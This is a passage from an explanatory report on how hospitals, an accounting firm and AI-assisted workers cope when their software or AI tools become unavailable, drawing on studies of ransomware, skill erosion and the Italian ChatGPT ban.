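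Patients arrived at about the usual rate, and the departments admitted a similar share of them. But staff found the work harder. The share of ratings indicating a high workload rose from 28.5 to 38.4 per cent at Linköping and from 22.9 to 41 per cent at Motala. Staff at Norrköping were too busy to collect ratings, and the department had more than twice as many patients per bed as usual.

Wretborn and colleagues suspect that two of the departments coped better because of the lists and extra staff, but three hospitals are too few to be sure. Motala was also the smallest, and its staff could see most of the department at a glance. If their explanation is right, a whiteboard can replace much of an expensive system, at least for a few days.

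"Only more slowly" describes these four days fairly well. But the departments had more than a month's notice of the planned part of the downtime. Their staff also wrote vital signs and urgent prescriptions on paper every day, even when the computers were working, so they had never entirely stopped working by hand. The study did not measure deaths or errors.

Surgery shows a similar pattern. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which patients whose operations coincided with downtime spent 10 per cent longer in the operating room and 4 per cent longer in hospital afterwards. The researchers looked at episodes of downtime lasting an hour or more over six years and found no effect on deaths within 30 days, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

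### What happens to patients during ransomware attacks

In a ransomware attack, criminals use software to lock an organisation out of its own systems and demand money to restore them. At a hospital, this disables far more than the records, and the disruption can last much longer than after a failed update. KFF Health News' *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* reports that a small technology team at Johnson Memorial Health in Indiana spent months recovering from an attack in October 2021.

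The most thorough study of the effects on patients is *Hacked to Pieces*, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026). They linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In an earlier version (McGlave et al.), they counted 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 that affected 163 hospitals. They followed each hospital from five weeks before the attack to about five weeks after it, and compared it with hospitals elsewhere in the same state, leaving out close neighbours that might be receiving its patients. As a second test, they compared it with hospitals that were attacked later.

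In the first week of a ransomware attack, the number of hospital patients fell by 17 to 24 per cent, then recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent.

The researchers focused on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began because a hospital under attack may send its sickest new arrivals elsewhere, which would distort any comparison. Patients already on the wards tend to be sicker than people who have recently gone home, so the researchers measured the gap in deaths between these two groups at attacked hospitals and subtracted the corresponding gap at the comparison hospitals.

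The appendix by Neprash and colleagues reports that the death rate rose by 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, against an average of about 3.7 per cent, or about one extra death for every 75 patients in hospital when the attack began. When the first results appeared, Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital was still "a really unlikely event", but that researchers had found few things that raised the risk so much.

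The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version used a broader comparison group and found an increase of only 0.77 points, on the edge of statistical significance. It also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving, or the 30-day figures may have been too variable to show an effect. The evidence that deaths rose is stronger, because the increase appeared with both comparison groups and was larger in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care.

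Hospitals hit by these attacks relied heavily on other hospitals with working computers. McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the emergency patients the attacked hospital would normally have treated, and neither version of the study found more deaths among the neighbours' own patients. Something similar happened in England in 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware struck many hospitals at once. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6 per cent fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals but no significant change in activity across the health service. Sending patients to neighbouring hospitals protects them, but it also means that a fall of about a fifth in an attacked hospital's patient numbers is a poor measure of how many it could have treated on paper.

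### Slow paperwork or missing equipment

The switch to paper does not account for all the extra deaths. Income from scans and other imaging fell by 44 per cent in the first week of an attack, about twice as much as patient numbers, while the number of clinicians at work did not change noticeably. Clinicians can write notes by hand, though it takes longer, but no amount of skill or time lets them produce a CT scan that way.

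Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* that attacks can disable many kinds of equipment. They reviewed 59 published studies from 13 countries, searched health forums on Reddit, and catalogued 316 harms or risks to patients. Cancer patients missed treatment when radiotherapy machines stopped, and the review links fetal deaths to the loss of remote monitoring. Other attacks disabled telephones, pagers, laboratory systems, ward alarms and electronic doors. A paper chart would have replaced hardly any of these systems. The catalogue can't be used to estimate how common each harm is, because people are more likely to write about dramatic cases.

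Paper records also do not seem to be very dangerous in themselves. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a review, covers 32 studies of deaths after the introduction of electronic health records. Nine found a fall, two found a rise and 21 found no significant change. Computers did better in a further 22 studies, of what the review classes as electronic medical records, with 14 finding fewer deaths and none finding more. But these studies compare computers with paper that staff used every day. When a hospital suddenly returns to paper, its staff are less practised at using it and its charts start out blank.

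The blank charts matter because a patient's allergies, medicines and earlier results are inside the system that has failed. In a press report that McGlave and colleagues quote, an employee of Universal Health Services, a hospital chain that criminals attacked in 2020, described having "no access to any patient files, history, nothing". Writing faster by hand would not solve this problem, because staff can't reach the information they need. A hospital can reduce the problem by keeping recent copies of essential records where an attack can't reach them.

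The evidence therefore suggests that the loss of equipment and information was the larger cause of the deaths, and that slow paperwork added to the danger. When hospitals lost only their records, the measured harm was mostly delay. But those failures lasted hours or days, while attacks can last weeks, and over that time tired staff and accumulated mistakes may make working on paper more dangerous. No study has separated the two causes within the same attack. They may also make each other worse. For example, a nurse without ward monitors may have to check on patients more often while spending longer on every chart.

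### Staff who trained on computers

A hospital may have kept records on paper for years even if the staff now on duty never did. According to NYSORA's *Anesthesia and Health Information Technology*, a 2014 survey estimated that 84 per cent of American academic medical centres would have electronic anaesthesia records by the end of that year. The prediction then was that within a few years hardly any new anaesthetists would have used a paper record in training.

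Written procedures do not help much if staff are unsure what they say. Swedish operating-room nurses interviewed for *When is digital documentation at its best* did not know exactly how to document care if the computers stopped, although they assumed they would use pen and paper. New employees' introduction to the digital system depended largely on what their colleagues knew, and one participant warned that a newcomer could learn it wrongly from a colleague who didn't understand it. If those colleagues are also the only source of knowledge about paper, the hospital will lose that knowledge when they leave.

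First-hand accounts of attacks show how hard the work is more clearly than why it is hard. A nurse at the University of Vermont Medical Center, which lost the technology for its chemotherapy infusions, could compare the weeks that followed only to working in a burn unit after the Boston Marathon bombing. In 2022, emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 for help because they were "drowning" in patients. Both accounts, which McGlave and colleagues take from the press, come from experienced staff or whole teams under strain, and it is unclear from either whether unfamiliarity with paper made things worse.

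Hospitals also have limited reason to spend much time practising manual work. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that 3.7 per cent of American general hospitals suffered such an attack between 2016 and 2021, or about 0.6 per cent a year. Ordinary downtime is more common, but it is usually short, and staff can often wait for the computers to come back. A nurse who qualified in 2015 at a hospital that already used electronic records could therefore have eleven years' experience today and never have worked a full shift with paper records.

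## Skill: an accounting team that lost its software

The effect of lost skill is easier to see in an accounting team in Finland than in a hospital under attack, because the team lost only one program, on a date its managers chose. The accountants went back to doing the work in spreadsheets, made a serious mistake that nobody noticed for months, and were still relearning the job about two years later.

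In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) describe a firm of almost 1,000 people that sells IT services and does other companies' accounts. It had long used a specialised program for its clients' fixed assets, alongside a general accounting system. Managers wanted everyone on a standard platform, so in 2015 they replaced both with one new system that did not automate fixed-asset work.

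The researchers discovered the consequences by accident in 2016, while interviewing accountants about automation in general. They later published a longer account, which differs from the first on some details. In the first account, the firm had used the program for over a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) puts it at seven years, from 2008.

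### Two sets of figures for every machine

Fixed assets are things like buildings, vehicles and machines that a company uses for years. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its working life, and the part they count as an expense each year is called depreciation. In Finland a company may record depreciation in its accounts without deducting it from its taxable income in the same year. Accountants say the deduction is left "on the shelf", to use later.

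Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and records €20,000 of depreciation a year. On its tax return it deducts only €12,000 in the first year and €15,000 in the second. The machine now has two values:

| | Value in the accounts | Value for tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| After one year | €80,000 | €88,000 | €8,000 |
| After two years | €60,000 | €73,000 | €13,000 |

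Anyone with a spreadsheet can do this for one machine, but the firm's clients included energy companies with large, complicated assets, and the tax rules change often. Shelved depreciation needs an extra tax form, and the official guidance gives little practical advice on filling in the forms. A mistake in a difference carries forward and is hard to trace after several years.

With the program, an accountant only had to enter what an asset cost and how the client planned to depreciate it. The program calculated both sets of figures, kept them consistent and produced a form identical to the tax office's own. It also prepared answers to questions tax officials were likely to ask, which one accountant said she just pasted into her replies. These accountants had almost no manual work left to practise on, unlike the NATS staff who corrected flight plans every day.

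### Forgetting, never learning and not knowing

An accountant called Sue in the study had 15 years at the firm and had done fixed-asset accounts before it began using the software. After the firm lost the software, she was no longer sure how to do them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing what something is, such as the purpose of writing off an asset, from knowing how to do it. The accountants had mainly lost the second kind of knowledge. A manager could therefore have talked to Sue about depreciation for an hour without noticing that she had lost the skill.

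Her colleague Amy had never done this work by hand, so she had no manual skill for the program to erode. She is an example of Bainbridge's worry that later recruits would lack the skills of the people they replaced. Her lack of manual skill was easy to overlook. She had been at the firm for eight years and worked on fixed assets, so anyone reading a staff list would have counted her as an experienced specialist.

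Sue had to recover knowledge she once had, some of which was out of date because the law had since changed. Amy needed someone to teach her. The obvious teacher was the "key user", a colleague the firm had appointed to attend outside training and keep the others informed, but the key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon after it. Neither paper compares how quickly Sue and Amy learned, so the case offers no evidence on whether forgotten skill comes back faster than new skill develops.

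The most damaging gap was that the accountants didn't know somebody has to allocate the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures to the client's assets. The old program had always done this automatically. While the firm was preparing the new system, the accountants asked for features they wanted, but they could not list everything the old program did. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," Amy said. Sue recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm had decided to leave out of the new package, which turned out to be the allocation.

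So nobody allocated anything. Sue remembered that the team noticed after a year, but the 2018 paper reports that the work went undone for two years. In the 2023 version, clients and the tax agency began asking after some months why the balance sheets did not match. Perhaps the questions came first and the team took longer to find the cause. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures, and an accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected them.

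Everyone at this firm knew the program was gone, but the manual work that replaced it produced a silent error. Checking more slowly would probably not have helped much, because the mistake was a missing step that nobody on the team knew to look for. An accountant could have checked every depreciation figure in the spreadsheet twice and found them all correct.

The accountants could have found the missing information in the old program, which had a help function that explained the steps behind each result at the press of a key. They rarely used it, and their team leader later said they should have used it more.

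### Learning the work again

The accountants began by reading the tax rules, the professional literature and the old program's manual. They could still open the program offline and see its past calculations for long-standing clients, so they worked out its method from those results. They copied its ready-made tax form into Excel and compared their new figures with its old ones. This solved some of the simpler cases.

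They also met to work through problems, asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law, and wrote manuals for themselves and for new staff. The firm ran workshops and sent them on courses at the chamber of commerce. The firm had only encouraged most of them to attend outside training while the software was running, but now it required them to.

The firm hired consultants from the program's supplier for the hardest cases. They traced the missing allocations with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and one of them said she no longer had to look everything up. Their team leader described the period as "really excruciating".

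Several of these resources were available only because the firm had given up the program voluntarily:

| What the accountants used | If the program had disappeared without warning |
|---|---|
| Tax law, professional literature and courses | Still available, though a course may be months away |
| Colleagues in other departments | Still available |
| The program's old results, forms and manual | Available only if the firm had kept copies |
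| The supplier's consultants | Unavailable if the supplier had closed, and in heavy demand if other clients had lost the program too |

The old results were especially useful because the accountants could check their own work against them. A firm that loses both its software and its records has to relearn the work without knowing whether its answers are right.

### How well the fallback worked

This case supports the argument that knowledge work can fall back on manual work more than one might expect. No physical process was running, so people who didn't know how to do the job had time to learn it, which Bainbridge's operators would not have had. The team corrected the error before the firm suffered a penalty.

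The work was wrong as well as slow, and outsiders had to help correct it, so "only more slowly" is a poor description of what happened. It also displaced people's other duties. Sue had mostly done ordinary accounting with some fixed-asset work, but after the change she spent most of her time on fixed assets. Her earlier work presumably went to somebody else or waited.

Some people at the firm understood the task. The head of the unit, whom the researchers call Carol, was highly proficient and was surprised that her accountants were not. When she asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. But Carol had a department to run and could hardly do every client's accounts herself. Knowing that someone can do the work is therefore of little use without knowing how many people can and whether they are free.

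Some of the mistakes after 2015 may reflect how hard the task is for anyone, not only lost skill. According to the 2023 paper, errors and unclear items were already frequent in the firm's tax reports before the program arrived. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after their use of the program, so the two causes can't be separated.

The accounting manager was frustrated that the firm had not bought an equivalent replacement, but he also called the change "a good return to the roots". He pointed out that people who have lost their know-how will not be alarmed when software gets a figure wrong. Relearning the work had enabled his accountants to judge whether a number made sense, and they would need that ability to catch silent errors even if the firm automated the task again.

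The manager wanted to automate the work again. Margins in outsourced accounting were so thin, he said, that "automation is the way to go". *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), a later article for general readers, reports that he still thought the software highly beneficial and believed complacency had caught his team off guard. The firm later added some automation to its new system for the more repetitive steps.

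The manager may be right. If the program saved more hours over its lifetime than the accountants spent relearning the task, the firm still benefited overall. Neither paper reports the hours or the cost, so neither this nor the team's manual coverage can be checked. The calculation would be different for a client who had to explain an incorrect balance sheet to the tax agency.

All of this rests on a few people's memories. The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews with 16 people, only three of whom had used both the old system and the new one. The 2023 paper raises the total to 25 interviews and includes four people who had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Their accounts agreed, but they were looking back on years of gradual change after the trouble had started, and people in that position may exaggerate how much they used to know.

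The case also comes from a single firm, which the researchers noticed because something had gone wrong there. They would have had much less to write about a team that moved back to spreadsheets without difficulty. On the other hand, Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025) that organisations are usually reluctant to discuss such failures. Nobody knows whether these failures are over-reported or under-reported overall. The case is good evidence that a fallback can fail in this way, but almost no evidence of how often this happens.

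### Why nobody saw it coming

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with a set of feedback loops. People can lighten a burdensome task by doing it attentively until they get better at it, which takes a long time, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. The researchers think people should do both.

When the software works well, people come to rely on it. In the researchers' model, this reliance makes them complacent, so they assume all is well without checking. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, let their knowledge of the rules go out of date and stop examining the results. As their skill declines, the task becomes harder to do without the software, which gives them another reason to rely on it.

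Managers add to the loss of skill through a second loop. Automation saves time and the firm performs better, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and the staff lose more skill. This firm had a sensible policy of having a key user and holding internal training sessions, but Amy remembered tuning out because the program would apply any new rules anyway, and nobody assessed what the accountants still knew. The key user was in effect the firm's only backup, and left shortly before the firm needed one.

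Neither loop produces a warning, because a skilled accountant and an unskilled one submit the same tax return as long as the software is right. The tax agency had no complaints, and Sue saw no danger because the program worked. Its help function may have made things worse, since knowing that an explanation was available reassured people who never opened it. Penttinen told Athow that the system was in a way "too perfect". If this is right, the firm might have been better prepared to lose a program that made an obvious mistake every few months.

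"Complacency" may be too harsh a word for some of this. Amy said she was too busy to look into things unless she really had to, and an accountant with a full workload seems to have little reason to study rules that a reliable program already applies. The decision made sense for her, but when everyone made it, the firm had no fallback. Only the managers could have prevented that, by paying for study time that would have looked wasted while the program worked.

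The law does not necessarily make them do so. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify how these people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they are competent to work when part of the system is unavailable.

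The loops are a plausible but untested reading of the interviews. The researchers built the model from what people at this firm told them, and did not measure reliance, complacency or skill. They showed it to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it matched their experience. Those four had volunteered an interest in the subject and had read a summary of the model beforehand, so their agreement adds only a little support. The model also cannot predict how many years a team takes to lose a skill, which is what a manager would most want to know.

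### From fixed rules to generative AI

The program did one narrow job by following rules its makers had written, but the researchers think generative AI can erode skills in the same way. *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, a teaching case by Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues about skill erosion in an accounting company, treats simple rule-based systems and large language models as varieties of one technology.

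Joona Ruissalo, a co-author of the 2023 paper, described to Athow how this might happen. An employee finds a prompt that gives good results and reuses it for months without thinking much about the task. Then the supplier replaces the model and the prompt stops working properly. The employee has to judge whether the new output is right, but may no longer be able to. Ruissalo expects junior staff to suffer most, because people who mainly evaluate an AI's output get fewer chances to learn the work. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Rinta-Kahila suggests that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding, and that accountants and lawyers face the same risk.

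The Finnish case supports these predictions only by analogy. Experiments that take AI assistants away from people give more direct evidence about forgetting, though they cover months rather than years.

A common answer is to automate the dull parts of a job and leave the thinking to people. *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* (Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues, 2019), which returns to the Finnish firm as one of three cases, recommends roughly this. But it also acknowledges that people may build expertise through careful, repetitive work, which makes the recommendation difficult to follow. Calculating depreciation for hundreds of vehicles looks like an ideal task to automate, and it may also be how an accountant learns to notice a wrong figure.

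Unlike the fixed-asset program, a generative AI chatbot sometimes makes visible mistakes, which give its users a reason to stay alert, though less of one as it improves. It can also teach. A firm that lost its accounting software today could ask a general-purpose AI to explain shelved depreciation, and might relearn the work much faster than Sue and Amy did, if the AI was still available and somebody could tell whether its explanation was correct.

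But fixed assets were a small part of the firm's work, and the accountants could still do the rest of their jobs. Losing an AI system that handled most of an accountant's tasks would leave far more to relearn at once. The supplier's staff also understood the work, having written the tax rules into the program themselves, so the Finnish firm could still buy the skill by the hour after its own accountants had lost it. A firm that lost a language model would have old tax returns to study but no written set of rules behind them, and the model's supplier may not employ anyone who knows how Finnish depreciation works.

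## What happens when AI assistants are withdrawn

The Finnish accountants had used their program for at least seven years when they lost it. Most people have had AI assistants for less time, and several research groups have studied how users cope when they suddenly lose access.

People who lose an AI assistant may return to their earlier performance or fall below it. Suppose an analyst used to write two reports a day by hand and writes four with AI. If she returns to two a day during an outage, her manual coverage is 50 per cent, as the formula 1/k predicts. If she manages only one and a half, her coverage is 37.5 per cent, and a manager who planned around her old speed would expect too much.

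### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for four weeks. This let economists compare Italian software developers with developers in nearby countries who still had access. GitHub records the time of every change users make to public projects, so the researchers could see who had been active each day.

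Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. This figure covers only software releases, the finished versions that developers publish for others to install. On a typical day, 2.4 per cent of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation. The developers may have put off some releases while they looked for ways around the ban.

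*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces their first paper, reports a different result from a larger sample. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub, such as submitting code, on a given day. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though these developers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers became about 10 per cent more likely to be active in the first two business days after ChatGPT was withdrawn, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they were slow to detect, or had been distracting them.

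Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, object that a few days is too short to judge software work, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. They followed developers for 16 weeks and counted their contributions. Productivity fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. Among novices, defined as the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Other users' productivity did not change significantly.

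| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period behind the main result | Two business days before the ban and two after it began | Four working days before and four after | Eight weeks before, four during and four after the ban |
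| Measure | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Contributions per week |
| Result | Down about 50% among users with an organisation | No overall change; less experienced users more active | Down 6.4% overall and 15.2% among novices |

The longer period does not fully explain why the last two papers disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that output was already about 8 per cent lower in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall. Kreitmeir and Raschky measure whether a developer was active on a given day, which would miss a drop from ten changes to five, but they report similar results when they count actions. The papers also define beginners differently, and both judge experience by the age of a GitHub account, so a veteran programmer with a new account could be counted as a beginner.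 The longer study is probably the better guide to a four-week loss, but the first-week findings still conflict.

Financial analysts also did worse during the ban. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. Tools that detect AI-written text indicated that these analysts had used AI less, and the effects were stronger among those whose earlier reports looked AI-assisted. The GitHub studies had no comparable evidence of who had been using ChatGPT.

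All these studies compare people's work without ChatGPT to their own recent work with it. A drop in performance may therefore mean only that they lost the tool's benefit. It doesn't show that they became worse than they were in 2022.

### Why the ban reveals little about dependence now

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it. Nearly everyone affected had done the same job without it the previous year, so they had little time to forget how. Employers had not yet reorganised their teams around it either. Developers have come to rely on AI more since then. In *Evolving with AI*, a 2026 study of developers, 61.3 per cent of respondents said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they first adopted them, and 14.5 per cent said it had fallen.

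Italians could also get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs jumped in the days after the ban. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed lines of code. The two research teams disagree about whether Italians could have switched to Claude or to Bard, Google's chatbot.

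Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out such substitutes. They found similar effects in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it did not, which suggests that few developers switched to Copilot. They also looked at the first week alone, assuming that few people would have a VPN so soon, and the results held. The jump in searches makes that assumption doubtful. If many Italians did keep using ChatGPT, these studies underestimate the harm that losing it would have done.

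People may now have fewer substitutes during an outage. Users reported trouble with Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini on the same day, 3 September 2026 (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*).

### Whether people return to their earlier level

Customer support workers provide the most encouraging evidence. One company gave its workers an AI tool that suggested replies to customers, which they could use, change or ignore. The tool occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during these outages, workers who had been using the tool still outperformed those who had never used it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, which reflected how the company's best workers answered customers.

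A month after getting the tool, workers were barely faster at handling chats during an outage than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved in this way. The evidence comes from a few outages and covers how long the chats lasted, but not whether each customer's problem was solved. These workers also read every suggestion and answered every customer themselves, so they got much more practice than someone who only watches an AI answer customers.

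*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials in which people who lost an AI assistant did worse than people who had never had one. In the second experiment, 585 people worked through 11 fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71 per cent of these, and the group without AI solved 77 per cent. The gap was larger in the first experiment, at 57 per cent against 74, but the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems. This probably removed more weak solvers from the group without AI, because those in the AI group could copy the assistant's answers.

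How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about as many as the group without AI. The groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand. But people with the AI chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may already have been inclined to make less effort.

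Part of the gap may also come from missed practice, since the people without AI had just solved 11 similar problems by hand and many of the others had not. An accountant who has prepared tax returns for twenty years doesn't lose that experience by using AI for 15 minutes.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found no such drop in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a realistic business task, some with an AI assistant and some without. Each had to answer an email from a boss by working out the cause of a problem and proposing a solution. Everyone then answered questions without AI, including one about the root cause of the problem. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better.

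At least two differences between the studies could plausibly explain their different results, though neither team tested whether they do. Cruces and colleagues paid people according to how well they did, up to about $18, while participants in the fractions experiments earned the same whatever they answered. The Argentine follow-up also asked about a problem that people had just worked on, whereas Liu and colleagues set new ones. During an outage, office workers have a reason to try, as in the Argentine study, but new cases keep arriving, as in the fractions experiments.

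The two studies agree more closely about effort. In Argentina, heavy users of the AI did well on the assisted task even if they made little effort, but they did substantially better afterwards only if they had stayed engaged with the task. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar association in two further controlled studies. Effort may protect people's skills, or people who like to think for themselves may do better with or without AI.

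These experiments took less than an hour, so they can't show what happens to experts who use AI for months. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one direct study of this in medicine, of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found these growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. A change in season or in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

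### When promised help does not arrive

People may also do worse because they were expecting help. To test this, researchers at a university in the American Midwest randomly assigned 71 undergraduates to three groups. One group had no AI, another could use ChatGPT throughout, and the third was promised ChatGPT before a staged IT fault made it unavailable. All the students did timed verbal, mathematical and writing tasks based on the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools.

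Students with ChatGPT did better at mathematics, and verbal scores did not differ between the groups. But students who expected ChatGPT and lost it wrote less and took longer than those who never expected it, even though both groups worked without help. The students who lost ChatGPT may have planned their time around it, or the fault may have annoyed them.

Afterwards the researchers offered the students a chance to improve their answers with what they called an advanced AI model, which gave wrong answers. Students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the model's, even though the fault might have made them more suspicious of AI. Their choice may have been reasonable, because a student who has struggled with a task has more reason to doubt their own answer.

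These results are preliminary, and with only about 24 students in each group they could easily change. If they hold up, they matter most for the hours after an outage, when staff are keen to clear a backlog. Having just struggled without the AI, staff may accept its silent errors more readily than usual. The results also suggest that managers should tell staff early if the AI is unlikely to return that day, so that they stop waiting and plan to work by hand, although managers often won't know.

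### Four days without language models

Unlike people in a laboratory, people at work can often put a task off until next week. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users of language models in South Korea who gave them up for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They wrote in an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

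Some participants postponed tasks until they could use AI again, and some gave tasks up. They also lowered their standards. A graduate student who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that they didn't have to be perfect. Participants often underestimated how long work would take without AI, and one had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. People who make this mistake would also give a manager too high an estimate of how much they could do in an outage.

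Asking colleagues for help might have made up for some of this, but participants worried about being a burden. One feared that others would call him a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks questions they could easily look up. Some who did ask other people found them more helpful than the AI.

Working without AI also had benefits. Participants said they understood their work more clearly because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and that the results felt more their own. They could do fewer tasks, so they thought harder about which ones mattered. The clearer understanding is encouraging for anyone who has to fall back on manual work, though nobody measured whether the work was better.

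These people combined deferral with a reduced service, which was enough for most of them. But the experiment lasted only four days, and they had agreed to it in advance, so anyone with an urgent deadline that week could have declined to take part. One undergraduate said she would have declined if she had had a coding assignment due.

### Unwilling or unable

The same undergraduate said she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. She added that she had little will to learn, since ChatGPT helped her so well. In an outage, an employer can often overcome this kind of unwillingness with higher pay or a direct instruction, and a real emergency may be enough, but none of these can quickly give people skills they have never learned.

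Developers' unwillingness to work without AI has made it harder for researchers to measure how AI affects their work. METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a new experiment in which 57 developers listed the tasks they planned to do and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, largely because more developers were declining to take part, as they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they had left some tasks off their lists for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

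These developers had typically contributed to open-source software for ten years, so most had worked for a long time before AI could do much programming. They could probably still do the tasks by hand. METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks contributed to the problem, though less than the developers' rising expectations of AI. Some would presumably have agreed to work without AI for more money, which would mean they were unwilling rather than unable to do so.

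Their reluctance was often reasonable. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If that estimate is right, *k* for these tasks is 10 and manual coverage is only 10 per cent. Waiting would also make sense during most outages. If the AI returns within 18 working hours, or a little over two days, the developer finishes sooner by waiting than by doing the whole task by hand, and can do something else in the meantime. However, METR warns that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. In its own data, returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and new ones 4 per cent less, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The true gains are probably larger, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

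Unwillingness and inability are harder to separate in other studies. In the fractions experiments, people could skip problems without penalty. Those who lost the AI skipped more problems and got more wrong than the comparison group, and each accounted for about half the gap in the number solved. The wrong answers look like inability, but the skipped problems could reflect either, since people also skip problems they can't do. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. The junior developer in the Korean study, who called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", may have been unable to find bugs or merely out of the habit of looking.

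People who are unwilling to work without AI can also become unable to. A developer who avoids every 20-hour task gets no practice at them, and Sue's experience in Finland suggests that people can lose the ability to do such work after some years without practice. This loss would be hard to detect in voluntary studies like these, because people who can no longer work without AI have the strongest reason not to sign up. A company that asks for volunteers to try a week without AI may therefore overestimate how well its staff would cope.

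## Keeping a human reserve or relying on a second machine

An employer whose staff can no longer work without AI can pay for them to practice until they can, or accept the loss of skill and spend the money on keeping the AI running. The second choice has worked well with earlier automation. Nobody expects a telephone company to connect calls by hand or a large employer to calculate its payroll on paper.

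### The case for doing without people

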